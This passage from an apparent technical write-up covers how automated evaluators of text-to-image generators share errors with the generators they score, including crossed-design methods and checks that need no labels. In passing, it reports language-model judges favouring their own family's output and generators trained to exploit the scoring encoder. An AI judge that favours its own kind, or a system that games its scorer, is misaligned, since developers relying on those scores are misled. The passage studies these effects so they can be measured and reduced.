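Combining images from several generators can also inflate a correlation. *TIQA* (2026) collected human ratings of images from ten generators, covering both overall quality and the quality of the written text in the images. The two ratings correlated at 0.98 when averaged by generator, but at only 0.51 on average among images from the same generator for the same prompt.

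A shared encoder may still matter as much as it first seemed, despite the drop from 0.45 to under 0.3, because it may be the reason that both systems count badly. As an extreme case, suppose it made both fail on all 100 counting prompts and on no others. The overall phi would be 1, but phi within the groups could not be calculated because neither group would have any variation. Splitting by skill can show whether the two systems fail on the same counting prompts, but not why they both count badly.

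Finer controls for prompt difficulty can hide more of the errors that an evaluator shares with a generator. If a developer rates a prompt's difficulty by how many generators fail on it, and most of those generators use CLIP, then prompts that CLIP represents badly will count as difficult. Comparing only prompts of equal difficulty would then remove the effect of the shared encoder, which the developer is trying to measure. It is safer to rate difficulty by something that doesn't depend on the encoder, such as the number of objects requested or how often people miscount them.

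In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), language-model judges favoured answers from their own model family, but adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If models from one family can predict each other's text because of what they share, the adjustment removes part of the family effect itself. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares language models' answers in two languages, treats its difficulty-adjusted result as a lower bound.

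### Crossing generators and evaluators

A stronger design uses generators and evaluators from two encoder families and measures phi for every generator-evaluator pair. For example, a developer could train two generators on the same images, one with CLIP's text encoder and one with SigLIP 2's, and pair each with an evaluator from each family.

| | CLIP evaluator | SigLIP 2 evaluator |
|---|---|---|
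| CLIP generator | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP 2 generator | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The effect of sharing is the average phi for same-family pairs minus the average for mixed pairs:

(0.40 + 0.30)/2 − (0.28 + 0.26)/2 = 0.08

If some prompts are hard for every system, all four values rise and the difference stays about the same. It also stays the same if one generator or one evaluator has higher values in every pairing.

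The evaluators need similar accuracy on each skill, because the possible range of phi depends on failure rates. Each family needs several generators and evaluators, or a quirk of one model could look like an effect of its encoder. The design also needs many prompts. If the four estimates were independent, the interval around 0.08 would extend about 0.13 on either side with 200 prompts, and it would take about 500 just to exclude zero.

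No published study seems to have run this full design on generated images with human-labelled errors. Rambhatla and Misra crossed two generators with two versions of CLIP, but they compared scores, not errors. Koyama and colleagues crossed 12 models as both generators and evaluators, but of captions rather than images. One unusual evaluator can distort a crossed comparison. In their study, LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions exceptionally low scores, and leaving LLaVA-1.5 out nearly doubled the estimate of Qwen's preference for its own captions, from 0.49 to 0.93.

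*IGenBench* (2026) used three evaluators from different companies to score infographics from ten generators. The evaluators ranked the generators almost identically, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored two Google generators lower than the other evaluators did. *IGenBench* takes this as evidence that Gemini does not favour Google's generators. But Gemini also gave Seedream-4.5, GPT-Image-1.5 and Qwen-Image lower scores than the other evaluators did, so it may be stricter in general. Its scores were 3 and 11 points below the OpenAI evaluator's for the two Google generators, and 5 to 12 points below for those three. These gaps show no clear favouritism, though evaluators with similar average scores could still miss different errors.

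Other benchmarks have tested Qwen judges on images from Qwen generators. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), replacing Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 with Qwen3-VL as the judge swapped two closely matched generators and left the rest of the ranking unchanged. In *GENIUS* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave every generator, including Qwen-Image, a lower overall score than the main judge did. Neither benchmark compared errors prompt by prompt.

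Studies of text have come closer, with mixed results. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was more lenient than DeepSeek-V3 towards output from a system built on Qwen. On one dataset, DeepSeek accepted 33.7% of the output from the version built on DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen accepted 14.1%. A difference in overall strictness can't explain both results, but human labels are needed to show which judge was right. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for the quality of the text and found that Claude and GPT judges scored their own families higher, while Llama 3 8B scored its own output lower. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference among judges for their own text after adjusting for how often each generator's text won and how often each judge chose text written by a model. It also cites a study in which no judge scored its own output, but judges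 favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

### A check without human labels

Gorbett and colleagues' test for contradictory verdicts also works on images. No image can show both exactly three cats and exactly four, so an evaluator that accepts both descriptions for the same image is wrong at least once. If it accepts k mutually exclusive descriptions, at least k − 1 of those verdicts are wrong. Rejecting both descriptions isn't necessarily an error, since the image might show five cats.

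A developer can run this check on the generator's own output. Suppose an evaluator accepts 70 of 100 images made for "exactly three cats", and also accepts 25 of those 70 as "exactly four cats". For those 25 images, the evaluator's approval is no evidence that the generator drew three cats rather than four. The check needs yes-or-no verdicts, so CLIP scores first need a pass threshold.

Some vision-language models often contradict themselves. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gave models statements about images, along with the negation of each statement. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the same answer to both every time on all three tests. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so less than 10% of the time.

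The format of the question also matters. On NegBench's negation captions for MS-COCO photographs, Gu and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B picked the correct one of four captions 93.2% of the time. When it judged each caption separately, it accepted the correct one and rejected the other three only 54.1% of the time. A developer who uses yes-or-no verdicts should therefore not rely on an evaluator's multiple-choice accuracy.

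Gu and colleagues turned such comparisons into a consistency score that needs no labels. Across 11 models on the same photographs, it correlated at 0.96 with a measure based on correct answers. Some of that correlation comes from overlap, because the measure includes accuracy on the separate yes-or-no questions, which the consistency score also uses. The correlation with multiple-choice accuracy alone was 0.83, and on MMMU, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, it was 0.54.

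Consistent answers can be wrong. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, language models gave the same answer in two languages 11,401 times, and 225 of those answers were wrong.

### When agreement between image judges helps

Developers sometimes act on a judge's choice only when a second judgment agrees. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested this on 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries. For each prompt, a judge chose one of three or four existing images. Seo scored the choices using people's ratings of how well each image fitted the prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing at random would average 0.730, and always choosing the highest-rated image would average 0.929.

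The main judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, beat random choice by only 0.039, while a CLIP score beat random choice by 0.069. The judge chose the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% for an even spread, and its choice changed for 60% of prompts when Seo reordered the images. The table shows the gain over random choice on the prompts where each kind of agreement occurred and on the rest. The 0.12 for the 8B judge is calculated from its other results.

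| Judge and type of agreement | Share of prompts | Gain with agreement | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, same choice in three orders | 40% | 0.141 | −0.030 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B and SmolVLM2 | 20% | −0.060 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B and CLIP | 49% | 0.099 | −0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, same choice in three orders | 57% | 0.12 | 0.068 |

Reordering the images shows which choices depend on position, so the 4B judge's choices were better when they stayed the same across orders. SmolVLM2, a smaller model from another developer, also tends to choose images in early positions. The two judges could therefore agree because they chose the same position, and their agreed choices were worse than random. CLIP scores each image separately and so cannot have this bias, which probably explains why its agreement was useful.

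The 8B judge showed almost no preference for the first position. Its choices were still better than random when they varied with the order, so requiring agreement would mostly have discarded good decisions. Seo concludes that developers should retest the agreement rule whenever the judge changes. A vote over the three orders is also worth trying, since it raised the 4B judge's gain on all prompts from 0.039 to 0.065 with about three times the computation.

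This experiment tests a shared position bias, not a shared encoder. But one of the four generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, includes the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, the model Seo used for scoring. A simple way to look for an effect of the shared encoder would be to compare how often CLIP ViT-L/14 and an unrelated encoder selected Stable Diffusion's images.

### Choosing a second evaluator

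A second evaluator is most useful if it detects the errors that the first one misses. Suppose the first evaluator accepts wrong images on 40 of the 65 counting prompts that the generator fails. Candidate A misses 30 of the 65 failures, including 24 of the 40 that the first evaluator misses. Candidate B misses 34 of the 65, but only 12 of the 40. If an image must pass both evaluators, 24 failures remain undetected with A and 12 with B, so B is the better choice even though it misses more errors overall. Requiring two approvals usually means rejecting more correct images, so the developer should also check how many each pair rejects.

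The comparison has to test the skill that the generator is failing at. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings and found that no evaluator matched the human ratings best on every skill. VQAScore was best for two-dimensional position, TIFA for number, and ImageReward for shape and texture.

Choosing an evaluator from a different company does not guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested a second decision model, from another company and with a different backbone, and its errors still correlated with those of language-model judges on six of seven sets of graded texts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends using judges from two model families and reporting how often they agree, which was 77% for its own judges. The agreement rate is more informative alongside human labels.

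### After optimization

Selecting or training on an evaluator's score changes which errors the generator makes, so the developer has to collect new images and labels afterwards. In the worked example, suppose training corrects 30 of the 36 failures that the evaluator can detect and none of the 44 that it can't. The generator now fails on 50 prompts instead of 80, and phi rises from 0.45 to 0.73. The evaluator still misses failures on 22% of all prompts, but these now account for 88% of the generator's failures, up from 55%. A developer who looked only at phi might think that training had done harm, and the evaluator's score alone wouldn't show how many errors remained.

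Training can also exploit the encoder used for scoring. *AdvFD* (2026) reports that generators trained to match image statistics from a fixed encoder can improve much more slowly when scored with encoders left out of training. A paper needs to name every model that scored images during training or selection so that readers can tell which evaluators are independent of the optimization. Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* for a system that rewrites prompts. They used GLIP to check objects, BLIP to check relations, an aesthetics predictor and a CLIP score, and added separate evaluators and 15 human annotators for the final tests. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports GenEval 2 results from both the official Qwen3-VL judge and an InternVL judge that answered the same questions. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) adds a DINO-based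 metric to standard FID because some of the features it used in training may be related to those behind FID.
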